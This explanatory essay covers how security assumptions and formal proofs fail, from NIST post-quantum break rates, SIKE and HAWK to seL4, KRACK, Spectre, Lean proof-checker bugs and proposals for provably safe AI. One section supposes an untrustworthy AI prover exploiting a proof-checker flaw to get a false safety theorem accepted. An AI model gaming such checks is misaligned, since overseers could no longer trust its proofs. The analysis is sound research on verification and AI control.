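Cryptographers have kept unusually good records of how often their assumptions fail. A large quantum computer could break RSA and the elliptic-curve schemes that protect most internet traffic, so NIST asked for replacements and in 2017 posted 69 complete submissions. Bernstein counted how many of these had publicly known breaks by 1 November 2023:

| Group | Submissions | Broken | Rate |
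| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Not broken during the first round of review | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Chosen by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Not broken in the first round, but not chosen | 20 | 2 | 10% |

"Broken" means that somebody had published a way to defeat the security property the scheme aimed for, using less computation than trying all the keys of AES-128, a standard cipher. NIST estimated that trying them all would take about 2¹⁴³ basic operations. Some of the broken schemes would still have taken a lot of computation to attack, and one missed the target by only 7 bits. But 20 of the 33 fell to attacks that researchers had demonstrated or shown to be very fast.

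Bernstein counted doubtful cases as unbroken. For example, Kyber's documentation estimated that attacking a later version of its smallest parameter set would take between 2¹³⁵ and 2¹⁶⁵ operations. The security target falls within that range, and the table treats Kyber as safe. The table also leaves out attacks that governments or criminals have kept secret. Unless Bernstein misclassified something, the true break rates can only be higher. But the rates apply only to the smallest parameters each team seriously proposed, and users who chose larger ones may have done better.

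These were serious proposals, mostly from experts who believed they had ruled out every attack. If NIST's 28 choices had each been 90% likely to be secure, independently of one another, the probability of 10 or more failures would have been about 1 in 4,000. NIST's choices also did worse than the schemes it passed over. Bernstein calculates that 28 schemes picked at random from the 48 would have done this badly less than 1% of the time. Perhaps NIST favoured speed, and faster schemes tend to be weaker. Or perhaps researchers concentrated on the schemes NIST had chosen, in which case the 10% figure for the others is too low.

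The 10 failures also came from only six attacks, which makes that 1% less impressive, as Bernstein acknowledges. One paper broke four of the chosen schemes because they all relied on the same kind of mathematics, and another broke two.

### SIKE

The best-known failure is SIKE, which grew out of a 2011 proposal. NIST moved it into the fourth round of its competition in July 2022, and researchers broke it a few weeks later. Its secret was an isogeny, a special kind of map between two elliptic curves. Finding such a map from the curves alone still appears to be hard, but for two people to arrive at the same key, each also had to publish what their secret map did to certain points.

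Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru worked out the map from that extra information using a 1997 theorem that SIKE's designers had no particular reason to consult. Another pair of researchers independently found a similar attack. The first demonstration recovered a key for the smallest parameter set in about ten minutes on one processor core. Follow-up work reduced the time for a much larger set to 11 seconds.

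Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, writes that using SIKE as a cautionary example "requires some nuance". There had been warnings, and as with timing attacks, somebody had seen part of the idea years earlier. In 2017 Christophe Petit used the extra points to attack variants of the scheme with unusual parameters. But anyone estimating SIKE's security in June 2022 from the best published attacks would still have overestimated it by more than a hundred bits.

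### What the count implies for a surviving scheme

The failure rate fell sharply as the schemes aged. Researchers broke 21 of the 69, or 30%, in roughly the first year. They broke 12 of the remaining 48 over the next almost five years, or about 6% a year. At that rate, a scheme unbroken in late 2023 would have about a 45% chance of failing within a decade. If the rate fell by another factor of five, the chance would be about 11%. The rate was higher for NIST's second-round choices, about 9% a year.

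There doesn't seem to be a more recent count of the 69, and the attacks that made news in 2025 and 2026 don't clearly add to the 33. The cr.yp.to blog lists papers from October 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that each claim to reduce the security of lattice schemes such as Kyber by a few bits. Keyfactor's *Mathematics* (2026), a security company's review of that summer's results, describes a proposed way to decrypt messages in Classic McEliece, one of the 28. The method wasn't practical, and nobody had yet confirmed it was correct. A quantum algorithm that would have threatened all the lattice schemes turned out to be flawed about two weeks after it appeared.

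If none of the 18 surviving choices has been broken since November 2023, that is encouraging, but less so than if their failures were independent. With independent failures at 9% a year, the chance of three years without a break would be less than 1%. But twelve of the 18 use lattices, and the other six use only three other kinds of mathematics. If each family tended to fail together, there would be only four separate things to break, and that chance would be about a third. One breakthrough against lattices could raise the number of broken NIST choices from 10 out of 28 to 22.

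HAWK, a newer scheme, had survived two rounds of expert review in a later NIST competition for signature schemes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that an AI model, working for about 60 hours with occasional guidance from a researcher, found an attack that roughly halves HAWK's effective key length. For a small version of the scheme, the attack reduced the expected work from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. Finding it cost about $100,000 in computing. The designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK on 29 July 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026).

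HAWK would probably count as broken by Bernstein's definition, though attacking its larger versions remains impractical. Universiteit Leiden (2026) quotes a researcher, Van Gent, who had already been working towards this kind of attack with a colleague and thinks they were missing only one modest step.

### Margins and forecasts

Designers guard against better attacks by making a scheme stronger than the known attacks require. AES-128 scrambles its input in 10 rounds, and the best attacks of the usual type reach 7. In the same project as the HAWK attack, the AI model made one of these attacks 200 to 800 times faster, but it still reached only 7 rounds and required an impossible amount of data. For the cipher LEA, the model turned a purely theoretical attack on 13 rounds into one that runs in under an hour. This did LEA's users no harm because the cipher has 24 rounds.

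To decide how large a margin should be, somebody has to forecast how quickly attacks will improve. Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul tried this in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001). They started from the judgement that a 56-bit key was adequate for commercial use in 1982. They assumed that a dollar buys twice as much computing every 18 months and that attackers' budgets double every ten years. For ordinary ciphers they expected no important new attacks, so the number of bits needed in year y is

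56 + (y − 1982) × (2/3 + 1/10)

which gives about 90 bits for 2026. For RSA they extrapolated from the history of factoring and assumed that better methods would also halve the work every 18 months. That adds another 2/3 of a bit a year, for a total of about 1.4. A margin of 30 bits would then last about 21 years.

The forecast has held up reasonably well for RSA, if cautiously. Lenstra and Verheul considered 1,024-bit keys adequate only until 2002, and nobody has publicly factored one yet. But the model assumes steady progress, so a margin measured in bits is poor protection against a new kind of attack, though it works well against gradual improvements. At one bit every 18 months, it would have taken 39 years for the small version of HAWK to lose the 26 bits it lost. SIKE lost nearly all its security at once, and larger keys would have made little difference.

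### Layering an old scheme with a new one

Defenders can also combine two schemes based on different problems, so that an attacker has to break both. For signatures, the sender signs each message with both an older scheme, such as Ed25519, which uses elliptic curves, and a new one, such as ML-DSA, NIST's lattice standard. The receiver accepts the message only if both signatures are valid. If someone breaks the new scheme's mathematics, as happened with SIKE, the old signature still protects against anyone without a quantum computer.

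Two schemes with independent 10% chances of failure would fail together 1% of the time. In practice, they usually run in the same program. In *Exploiting ML-DSA bugs* (June 2026), Bernstein estimates how many keys attackers will be able to break through software flaws, assuming that the ML-DSA standard itself is sound. The calculation runs as follows:

- About 50 libraries will implement ML-DSA, with 100,000 to 200,000 lines of new code between them.
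- Older cryptographic libraries had between 0.45 and 1.19 reported vulnerabilities per thousand lines added. That implies between 45 and 237 in the new code, and Bernstein uses 100, or two per library.
- About one in eight will be severe, meaning that an attacker can quickly forge a signature on any message. A quarter of the libraries will therefore start out with a severe flaw.
- Developers will fix a fifth of the flaws each year. With half the libraries dating from the start of 2025 and half from the start of 2026, 18% of keys will be exposed in 2027.

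If a billion ML-DSA keys are in use, an estimated 180 million or so of them (about 18%) are breakable without any progress in mathematics. For Ed25519, whose software has had years longer to mature, the estimate for 2027 is 1.6%.

If the flaws were independent, about 0.3% of users who signed with both schemes would be exposed. Bernstein estimates 4.1%, mostly because of an assumption that a fifth of severe flaws give the attacker control of the whole program, including the part that checks the other signature. Running the two checks in separate programs could therefore help more than improving either check.

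The 18% could easily be wrong by a large factor. Nobody has yet reported a severe flaw in the newer ML-DSA libraries, although both of the official 2017 implementations of its predecessor had one. The model treats the average library as typical of the average key, but a few heavily reviewed libraries may produce most of the keys. It also leaves out the effect of AI on how quickly programmers introduce and find bugs. Bernstein has campaigned for layering for years, but the advantage of using both schemes doesn't depend much on the 18%, since a higher or lower flaw rate would raise or lower both figures together.

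The old layer will eventually lose its value. Bernstein's median guess is that someone will secretly have a quantum computer able to break Ed25519 in 2029, and in the model that machine breaks about 33,000 of a billion keys in its first year. On these figures, the old signature would still protect most people for several more years. According to PostQuantum.com (October 2026), NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve schemes at all approved key sizes after 2030, though it will still validate products that combine old and new methods for exchanging keys. Ordinary computers might also threaten the old layer. By late November 2026, PostQuantum.com's news page was reporting a third claim of a faster non-quantum attack on the elliptic-curve problem, but nobody had shown an advantage at real key sizes.

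### Two surprises in 2026

In September 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude, the company's AI model, to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit number from a public list of challenges. The record had been 829 bits from 2020 until earlier that month, when Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits with AI agents. PostQuantum.com described both results in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. The agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors and ran it on otherwise idle machines.

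No hardness assumption changed. The underlying method, the number field sieve, dates from around 1990, and a well-known formula gives the work it requires. An 896-bit number takes roughly seven times as much work as an 829-bit one, and a 1,024-bit number takes about thirty times as much as an 896-bit one. Weis said that 1,024-bit keys were now vulnerable to many organisations with large fleets of graphics processors. Lenstra and Verheul's model allows for computing getting cheaper for a known attack, and anyone who had followed their advice would have given up 1,024-bit keys long ago.

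3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and decades of research produced only slight improvements. Finding the shortest paths between all pairs of n points in a network seemed to need about n³ steps. Researchers formally hypothesized that neither problem can be solved substantially faster, then used reductions to show that many other problems must be hard if these two are.

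*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses. Claude found the central algorithm, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. It solves 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps and all-pairs shortest paths in about n^2.9995. For a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2% below n², before counting any overhead. The new 3SUM exponent would halve the work only once n reached 2¹²⁵⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

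Theorists lost much more than 2%. Fischer (2026), in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems*, explains that the reductions remain correct but that a large body of results built on the two hypotheses has become "vacuous". A reduction from 3SUM is no longer evidence that a problem is hard, and for many such problems it now gives a faster algorithm. Within weeks, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, found a different algorithm for 3SUM that takes about five pages to explain, and used the same approach to refute a related hypothesis that the first method couldn't refute. A third major hypothesis in the field, about testing whether logical formulas can be true, has not been refuted.

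Estimating risk from hardness assumptions requires both the chance that an assumption is false and the amount of security lost if it is. The 3SUM assumption was disproved after decades of failed attempts, which should raise the estimated chance of falsehood for assumptions with a similar record. But the loss was so small that a system with even one bit of margin would have stayed secure, whereas no practical margin would have been enough for SIKE. The length of time an assumption has stood is some evidence of whether it is true, but very little evidence of how much security would be lost if it were false.

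Alman and Vassilevska Williams themselves had made some of the failed attempts, using similar approaches with other algebraic identities. Some proofs also seemed to support the hypotheses. Researchers had shown that any algorithm that only adds and compares path lengths needs about n³ steps to find shortest paths. Those theorems are still true, but they don't cover the new algorithm, which converts the problem into one about counting triangles in a network and solves it by multiplying matrices of whole numbers.

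## What does a formal proof rule out, and how have proven systems failed?

Programmers can often prove how a program will behave without the hardness assumptions that most cryptographers need, because a program's instructions determine what it does. In formal verification, they write down precisely what a program must do (its specification) and prove that the program always does it. A computer checks every step of the proof.

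A verification theorem has the form

for every input x: if A(x) holds, then S(x, P(x)) holds

where P is the program running on a mathematical model of the machine, A is the list of assumptions, and S is the specification, which says which outputs are acceptable for each input.

A simple example is lean-zip, a version of a popular compression library. Ten AI agents wrote it and proved it correct in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. As *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* explains, one of the main theorems is that for any data smaller than a gigabyte,

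decompress(compress(data)) = data

The theorem covers every possible file of that size. Nobody could test them all, because the number of such files has about 2.6 billion digits.

This theorem would also hold for a useless compressor that returned its input unchanged, as long as the decompressor did the same. It doesn't cover files that the compressor never produced, and an attacker would probably send the decompressor one of those. Lean-zip comes with other theorems, but somebody still has to judge whether together they guarantee what users need.

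### The seL4 kernel

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls other programs' access to the computer's memory and devices. seL4's developers have proved that its C code does exactly what its specification describes. For some versions, they have also proved that the machine code matches the C, and that the kernel stops one application from changing another's data, blocking its access to resources or obtaining its secrets without permission.

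The proof relies on invariants, which are statements that are always true while the kernel runs. One invariant might be that no two applications own the same memory unless they have agreed to share it. The developers prove that the invariant is true at the start and that each operation the kernel offers keeps it true. It must therefore be true after any sequence of operations, including those nobody has thought of.

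A formal proof rules out whole kinds of attack within its model of the system. seL4's *What the Proof Implies* lists buffer overflows, several kinds of pointer error and arithmetic overflows among the flaws that can't occur in verified versions of the kernel. The specification describes everything the kernel may do, and writing past the end of an array isn't part of it. The proof would therefore exclude these flaws even if the developers had never heard of them.

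The theorem holds only under the assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The main ones are:

- About 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct.
- The hardware behaves as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are either absent or well behaved.
- For the proof that secrets don't leak, the model includes every channel through which information can travel. The developers say openly that this is false, because the model leaves out timing.

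The proof would therefore not cover Kocher's timing attack. The developers also assume that the underlying logic is consistent and that the proof checker works. Users have to set the system up properly too. If they give one application permission to write to another's memory, the kernel will allow the write.

Developers can shorten a proof's list of assumptions over time. The original paper, *seL4*, also assumed that the compiler was correct, but on some processors an automatic tool now checks the compiler's output.

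In *BP*, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) quote an earlier remark that the value of a formal guarantee is that it concentrates the remaining doubt on the assumptions. An assessor can study a page of assumptions instead of thousands of lines of code, but the list of assumptions can be incomplete. For example, the Rowhammer attack changes data in one part of a memory chip by repeatedly accessing nearby parts. Many proofs relied on models in which memory changes only when something writes to it, and few people would have thought to state that as an assumption.

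*Guarantees in Software Security* (Böhme, 2024) describes how researchers attacked two designs for protecting sensitive code on small devices. The designers had presented both as provably secure, but the models used in the proofs left out seven things an attacker could do, and relied on nine assumptions the researchers could exploit.

Still, seL4's record is impressive. The project reports no functional defects in about 10,000 lines of verified code over more than 15 years. At the rates Bernstein used for older cryptographic libraries, we would expect 5 to 12 reported vulnerabilities in that much code, and even at the lower rate the chance of none would be about 1%. The comparison is rough, since a kernel isn't a cryptographic library and the project is reporting on itself. A "defect" here also means only a departure from the specification, so harmful behaviour that the specification allows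 wouldn't count. The unverified code in the same kernel is a better comparison, and the developers found small defects in every class of it.

### Where researchers found the bugs

A proven system can still fail if the specification is wrong, an assumption is false, or the proof or the tools that check it contain an error. Several studies have looked for such failures.

In a 2011 study, researchers tested 11 C compilers, which turn C code into machine code. They generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. They reported 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers.

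One of the 11 was CompCert, which comes with a proof that the machine code does what the source code requires. Apart from a handful of crashes, the researchers describe eight bugs in it. Six were in a part that nobody had verified. The other two arose because the model of the processor didn't limit the size of a number that has to fit in 16 bits. The researchers spent about six years of processor time looking for bugs in CompCert and found none in its verified middle stages, whereas every other compiler had bugs in those stages. According to Böhme, later researchers found problems in CompCert's proof, including a false axiom and a specification that missed a case involving programs with several source files.

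Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems in which several computers keep copies of the same data. The hard part of such a system is the protocol that keeps the copies consistent when machines crash or messages go missing. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for protocol bugs and found none, but they found 16 bugs elsewhere.

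Eleven of the 16 bugs involved the layer connecting the verified code to the network and the disk. One let a user hide extra commands inside a single request, much like SQL injection. Another crashed the server inside code that a tool had generated from the verified program, because the proof did not cover how much memory the program needed.

Two more bugs were in specifications. One system was supposed to ignore duplicate requests so that it wouldn't carry out the same command twice. The researchers turned this feature off by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew the specification didn't require the feature and didn't consider this a bug. Either way, the proof didn't guarantee that the system would ignore duplicates.

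The last three were in the verification tools. One system's build tool reported that the code was correct if the program that searches for proofs crashed, even if the code asserted something false. The copy of that program supplied with the system did crash, because of incompatible libraries.

The researchers also sampled a year of bug reports for four unverified systems in real use. Only 12 of the 555 bugs were in the protocols. The researchers warn against comparing the counts directly, but the breakdown shows that a proof can work perfectly for the part of a product it covers and still leave most of the product's bugs in place.

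*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reported 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries with verified code. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in part of the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the verified material, where three specifications were wrong and one proof was false.

Libcrux's developers had replied to earlier findings that one bug was in fallback code and another in an unverified wrapper. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026), from Kobeissi's own firm, quotes this reply and then describes three bugs in the verified part. The first two bugs, as the developers describe them, fit the pattern in the other studies, but people who install a verified library also run its unverified code.

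A blog post reports a similar result for lean-zip. The proofs and documentation were removed so that an AI agent wouldn't know the code was verified, and the agent then attacked it. After 105 million fuzzing runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code. It found a crash in the unverified part that reads archive files, and a buffer overflow in the software that runs all Lean programs.

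| Verified software | Bugs | In unverified code | In the specification or machine model | In the proof or its tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CompCert, excluding crashes | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Three distributed systems | 16 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| libcrux and hpke-rs | 13 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| lean-zip | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 39 bugs, 28 were in unverified code that the proofs had assumed would work. The studies counted bugs in different ways, so the exact share means little. The compiler tests were aimed mainly at the middle stages, and Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for protocol bugs, so where people looked can't alone explain the concentration in unverified code. Most of the 28 were familiar kinds of error that more testing or verification could have caught.

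### KRACK

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke WPA2, the protocol that protected most Wi-Fi networks. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a blog post about the attack, discusses why a formal proof of security had not ruled it out.

A laptop joining a network exchanges four messages with the router to agree on a new key. When the third message arrives, the laptop starts using the key and sets a counter to zero. It then uses a new counter value for each packet of data, so that it never encrypts two packets in the same way. The laptop sends the fourth message to confirm that the key is in place. If the router doesn't receive that message, it sends the third one again.

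An attacker within range can block the fourth message. The laptop then receives the third message twice, installs the same key again and resets the counter. It then reuses old counter values, which lets the attacker decrypt traffic, much as with a reused one-time pad.

Vanhoef (2017), in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, notes that researchers had proved separately that the negotiated key stays secret and that the encryption is secure. The attack contradicts neither result, because the attacker never learns the key and the encryption is secure only if counter values don't repeat. Nobody had proved that the protocol that negotiates the key would always use the encryption safely.

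Informal reasoning about the repair also failed. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) recounts that Vanhoef and Piessens proposed a fix and the standards body adopted a slightly different one, but in 2018 the pair found new versions of the attack that got around both. Cremers and colleagues then built the first model detailed enough to reproduce the attacks, and proved that a later set of fixes stops these and a much larger class of attacks. The model had to include features that seem to have nothing to do with security, such as a power-saving mode. The standard runs to more than 3,000 pages, and the researchers knew which of its features to include partly because the attacks had already happened.

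### Spectre

Spectre, made public in January 2018, exploits a shortcut in most modern processors. When a program has to choose between two paths, the processor guesses which one the program will take and starts working on it early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results. But the discarded work has already affected the cache, a small, fast memory, and an attacker can detect the change by timing later operations.

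Murray and van Oorschot describe a program that checks whether an item is within a list before reading it. In an ordinary model, the program can never read past the end of the list. A real processor may briefly read past the end before the check has finished, leaving a trace in the cache. A proof of which parts of the cache the program changes could therefore be correct for the model but wrong for nearly every computer on sale.

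Böhme writes that Spectre violated a property of seL4 that researchers had proved five years earlier, namely that information flows only where the security policy permits. The loss of security was real, but the theorem is still strictly true because it covers only information that passes through stored data, not information revealed by timing.

Researchers have since begun to prove what processors can leak. *Granite* (2026) describes a method for checking a processor's design against a statement, about 700 lines long, of everything its instructions may reveal. The method can handle branch predictors, the components that make the guesses. It replaces an assumption about the whole processor with a much shorter statement that people can read. The proof still assumes a model of the memory system. It also covers only the circuit's design, so it does not rule out Rowhammer, which depends on the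 physics of the finished chip.

### Proof checkers under attack

A proof checker usually relies on a small core program to verify each step, so that errors elsewhere in the software can't make a false theorem pass. In July 2026, two flaws in Lean's core showed that a reliable core is hard to build.

Lean's developers fixed the first flaw on 22 July, after Patrick Hulin found it with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). A malicious program could use it to make Lean accept any false statement. Three days after the fix, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Both Lean and Nanoda, a separately written checker, accepted it, according to *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026). On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan traced the problem to a second flaw in the core, and a fix came out the same day.

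According to Lean's release note, Kumar combined the flaw in Lean, which Nanoda didn't share, with an unrelated flaw in Nanoda, so that a single file got past both checkers. Two separate checkers are very good protection against honest mistakes, because a mistake is unlikely to trigger a different flaw in each. They give much less protection against someone who studies both and builds a file to exploit a flaw in each.

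In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as correct. This time the fault was outside Lean's core, in a function that cuts pieces out of text. The security company found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

Somebody had to exploit these flaws deliberately, so they cast little doubt on proofs written in good faith. They matter more if the person or AI writing the proof wants a particular result, because exploiting a flaw is the only way to get a false theorem accepted. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, commented that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

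For example, suppose a safety theorem has a 50% chance of being true, and an AI system will find a proof 90% of the time if it is. If the theorem is false, the system has a 1% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the proof checker. Once the checker accepts a proof, the chance that the theorem is false is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.9), or about 1%. If the system could exploit a flaw 20% of the time, that chance would be about 18%. These numbers are invented, but they show that an accepted proof is weaker evidence when it comes from a more capable and less trustworthy prover.

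### Proposals for provably safe AI

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that proof is the only reliable way to constrain an AI more intelligent than its makers, because no amount of intelligence can make a false theorem true. They propose that AI systems write programs along with proofs that the programs meet human requirements. A simple checker could verify each proof, so people wouldn't need to understand or trust the system that wrote it. Special hardware would run only code that has a valid proof.

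In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues describe a more general framework with three parts: a model of how the AI system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification according to the model. The result can be a bound on the probability of harm instead of a guarantee that harm never happens.

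The main objection is that nobody can write the first two parts, the model and the specification, for the harms that matter most. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs about software don't extend to the physical world, which is too complicated to model and measure precisely enough. To prove that a DNA-printing machine will never make anything dangerous, for example, engineers would need to know how every possible sequence affects living things. No such model exists, and the specification would also need a definition of "dangerous".

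Proponents reply that the framework doesn't require a perfect model. A model can be conservative and include its own uncertainty, and engineers can monitor the system and switch it to a simpler fallback if the world stops behaving as the model predicts. They can also prove narrower claims, such as that the DNA machine prints only sequences from an approved list, or that a chip stops working without a regular digital permit.

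The narrower claims are much more realistic, and some would be valuable. A proof that every order passes through a screening program would rule out every way of bypassing the screening in software, including ways nobody has imagined. But it wouldn't show that the program recognises every dangerous sequence. The claim "never cause harm" covers every attack channel, but it is too vague to prove. A claim such as "never print a sequence that isn't on this list" is precise enough to prove, but it assumes the list is complete.

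The reply about uncertainty is weaker. A proof that the probability of harm is below one in a million establishes that bound only if the model is sound, so someone still has to estimate the other terms in Ord and colleagues' formula. A monitor helps when the model fails gradually or visibly, but an attack that exploits something missing from the model may produce nothing the monitor can detect.

### Cheaper proofs

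Another strong objection to proofs, until recently, was that they took too much work. The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools, for fewer than 10,000 lines of code.

AI has greatly weakened this objection. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). A human-led project with the same goal had begun in 2024 with five years of funding.

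An operating system's specification is long, and people can misread even a correct one. Fermat's Last Theorem, by contrast, takes one line to state, and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for centuries. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to prepare two lectures on it. Agents that can prove almost anything true don't remove this risk, because they will also prove the wrong theorem if someone gives it to them.

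*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports on AI agents that built verified programs for checking the output of other software. It states that specifications are the remaining risk. No human read the trusted code that interprets the input files. The agents built two checkers for each file format, so that some errors showed up as disagreements between them. Different tools checked the two sets of proofs, so a single fault was less likely to affect both. The specifications had no comparable protection, and those for both checkers could contain the same misunderstanding.

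Making proofs easier to produce should still improve specifications. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that makes random changes to a verified program and looks for damaged versions that still pass. For one function, it needed about 8,000 attempts on average to reveal that the specification lacked protection against duplicate requests. That is a lot of work for a person but very little for a fleet of AI agents. Developers can also verify more of the surrounding code, where 28 of the 39 bugs were. But the tool only finds gaps in the specification of protections that the program already has. RSA software in 1995 had no defence against timing attacks, so the tool would have had nothing to remove.

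## How does a more capable attacker change the estimate?

A proof holds against an attacker of any ability, as long as its assumptions are true. Test results give less assurance against stronger attackers, because they only record what people and programs of a certain skill found in a certain time. No company can hire testers more capable than any that exist, so assessors have no record of how their system would fare against a much stronger attacker that appears later.

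### Flaws beyond the testers' reach

Suppose every flaw in a system has a difficulty, and an attacker finds all the flaws below its own level of ability and none above it. If testers have searched the system and the developers have fixed everything they found, then

flaws open to the attacker = flaws with a difficulty between the testers' level and the attacker's

An attacker no more capable than the testers finds no flaws that they missed. The estimate for a more capable attacker depends on how many flaws are slightly too hard for the testers to find, and the testers' results include none of those.

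Assessors can still learn something about the undiscovered flaws if several generations of testers have searched the same system, each stronger than the last by about the same amount. Say the first generation finds 80 flaws, the second finds 40 that the first missed, and the third finds another 20. If the halving continues, the fourth generation will find 10, the fifth will find 5, and all generations after the third will find about 20 in total. If each generation instead finds 80 new flaws, the data give no upper limit on how many remain.

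| New flaws found by three generations | Forecast for the next generation | Forecast for all later generations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80, 40, 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 80, 56, 39 | 27 | 91 |
| 80, 80, 80 | 80 | no limit |

When the number of new flaws falls slowly from one generation to the next, the forecast is very sensitive to the rate of decline. If each generation finds 80% as many new flaws as the one before, all later generations together will find four times as many as the most recent one did. At 90%, they will find nine times as many.

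The model also assumes that difficulties stay fixed, which wasn't true of timing flaws once Kocher had published.

Real attackers also can't be ranked on a single scale of ability. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to play against KataGo, which plays Go far better than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games by leading KataGo into a particular kind of blunder, although human amateurs could beat the program. Players stronger than the program had been testing KataGo for years without noticing the weakness. An assessor who compares only general ability can therefore miss an attacker who is better at one relevant skill.

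### Why the attacker needs only one flaw

Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, showed that even an attacker with far fewer resources than the defenders can have the advantage. Suppose a product such as Windows 2000 has a million bugs, and it takes a billion hours of searching, on average, to find any particular one. An attacker with a day job searches for 1,000 hours a year and should find

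1,000,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 1 bug

A defender with ten million hours of testing a year finds about 1% of the bugs, or 10,000. The chance that the attacker's bug is among them is also about 1%.

Anderson's published figures of 100,000 bugs and 10% are ten times too high for these inputs. Anderson also writes that the defender will find the attacker's bug after ten years, but the chance by then would be only about 10%. These errors make the argument look weaker than it is. To have a 95% chance of finding that one bug, the defender would need three billion hours, or three million times the attacker's annual effort.

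Anderson considers three ways the defender's position might improve. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, the attacker needs 100 times as many hours, but that is still only 1% of the defender's effort. A single change may also remove a large group of flaws. For example, if half the flaws are of the same type, a new compiler might remove them. Or developers can make the security-critical part small enough that they can find nearly all its flaws.

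A small system helps because the attacker's advantage comes from the number of flaws. If a program has ten bugs instead of a million, each just as hard to find, the attacker has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding one in a year. An attacker who searches a thousand times more efficiently has about a 1 in 100 chance, but would find about 1,000 bugs a year in the million-bug program.

In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor objects to the saying that attackers need only one flaw, because it treats finding and fixing bugs as a security team's only job. Defenders can also add layers of defense, so that one flaw isn't enough. But layers lose their value quickly as attackers improve. If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting through each of three independent layers, the chance of getting through all three is 0.1%. If a stronger attacker has a 50% chance at each layer, the chance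 of getting through all three is 12.5%, which is 125 times as high.

### More machines and better methods

An attacker can become more capable by buying more computers. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied the effect of this, using more than four years of processor time on almost 300 open-source programs. They took the results of two popular fuzzers and calculated how more computing power would have changed them. Twice as many machines would find the same flaws in half the time. But each additional flaw found in a fixed time would require multiplying the number of machines, so the number of new flaws would grow only with the logarithm of the computing power.

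Böhme and Falk give the example of Google fuzzing its software on 25,000 machines until it stops finding bugs. Google then uses 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. By their law, an attacker with 250 million machines and the same fuzzer would find at most five more in a month. They put the chance that an attacker with 5 million machines finds one at about 15% or less. That looks too low, because five bugs for a hundredfold increase is about 0.75 per doubling, which would give the attacker roughly an even chance of finding at least one.

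The law is reassuring if the attacker can only add machines. But if each tenfold increase in computing power counts as a generation, each generation yields about as many new flaws as the last. This is the 80, 80, 80 case, in which we cannot tell from the results how many flaws remain. The trend can also change. For the software library libxml2, the fuzzer's coverage followed one line for a while, then rose unexpectedly and followed another.

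The law applies only to running more of the same fuzzer. A searcher that can read code and reason about it may easily find a flaw that a fuzzer would almost never hit by chance. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a Firefox flaw that fuzzers had missed for years, although a very small test case can trigger it.

### The surge of 2026

In the spring of 2026, much more capable searchers examined software that weaker ones had been testing for years. On 7 April Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model the company considered too good at hacking for general release. The results are the closest thing we have to an experiment on how much earlier testing had missed.

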